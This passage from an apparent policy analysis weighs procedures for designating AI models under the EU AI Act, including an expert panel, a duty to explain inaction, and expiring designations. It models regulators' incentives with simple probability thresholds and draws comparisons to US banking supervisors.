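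The AI Office could list models below the threshold twice a year, check public test results and user numbers, and record whether each model needs a closer look. If 40 models were on the list and each check took three working days, the two rounds would take 240 working days a year, or roughly one full-time post. Official tests of the same number of models would need about seven posts. Most providers must already document the computation they used for training, and the AI Office can ask for those records. Providers of free, open-source models are generally exempt unless the model has systemic risk, so the office would have to estimate the computation used to train exempt models.

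The panel could act as a second authority, playing part of the FDIC's role without the power to designate. It could formally recommend a designation, and the Commission would have 60 days to adopt it or explain its refusal. This would avoid a dispute over which body is responsible, but the Commission could still refuse.

Recent proposals for the AI Office's procedures address related questions but not designation. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to draft rules for cases about AI systems, meaning applications built on models. The institute, an advocacy group, supports the draft's limitation periods and safeguards for access to the case file, but asks for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Similar protection would be useful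 for people who report on models below the threshold, because an employee or a customer may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous.

### Which safeguards encourage overreach

Requiring extra approvals, or always giving the firm another chance first, slows down both justified and unjustified action. Automatic escalation speeds up both. A duty to explain inaction can speed up justified action more than unjustified action, but only if officials face worse consequences for a weak explanation than for a good one.

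Suppose an official fears 1 unit of blame for either a needless intervention or a missed danger. As before, the official acts only if the probability of danger, p, is above 50%. Now suppose the official must also explain inaction.

If every explanation takes the official 0.5 units of effort, regardless of the facts, acting is better when 1 − p is less than p + 0.5, so the threshold falls to 25%. But if an explanation takes more than 1 unit, the official will act even when the firm is certainly safe, because acting is less trouble.

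Suppose instead that an informed reader checks the explanation, so that inaction becomes harder to defend as evidence of danger grows. If the burden of explaining inaction is 9 × p, acting is better when 1 − p is less than 10 × p. The threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%, the same one that served the public in the earlier example. When there is no sign of danger, explaining inaction adds no burden and the official has no reason to act.

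Nobody can set these costs so precisely, but the comparison favors short explanations with a critical reader over long forms that nobody checks. The panel would be a suitable reader of the AI Office's explanations because its members can judge technical claims. EU law already requires the Commission to give reasons when it designates a model, so a duty to explain a refusal to designate one would make the requirements for the two decisions more equal.

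None of this would stop an official from designating a model in order to punish its provider. Preventing that still depends on fair procedures and quick courts.

### Designations that expire

A designation could end after a fixed period unless the authority renewed it with fresh evidence. This would limit the cost of a needless designation, so the authority could reasonably act on weaker evidence. Suppose a needless designation costs the provider €5 million a year and lasts four years, while failing to designate a dangerous model causes €100 million of harm. Designation is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 20/120, or about 17%. If designations ended after one year, this threshold would fall to 5/105, or about 5%, provided the authority renewed them for dangerous models.

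That condition is the weak point, because a lapse makes inaction the default again. If the authority renewed 80% of justified designations each year, only 51% would survive three renewals. Providers could also time their lobbying to the renewal date. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, by contrast, must review each designation every year, but the designation continues unless the council votes to end it.

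When the OCC sets an individual capital requirement for a weak bank, supervisors can keep it for more than 18 months only if they state the specific concerns that justify it and obtain approval. The Commission could do something similar under the AI Act by committing to reassess each designation after a year, without waiting for the provider to ask. It might also be able to write an end date into a designation, since the Act does not expressly forbid one. A general rule that designations lapse would need a change to the law.

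A one-year designation might suit AI models better than banks, because a provider may replace a model within that time. It suits open-weight models less well, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it after the provider replaces it.

A decision not to designate a model could expire, as permission to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open already does. If the AI Office declined to designate a model after an alert, its decision could expire after six months, and the office would then have to examine the model again or explain why nothing had changed.
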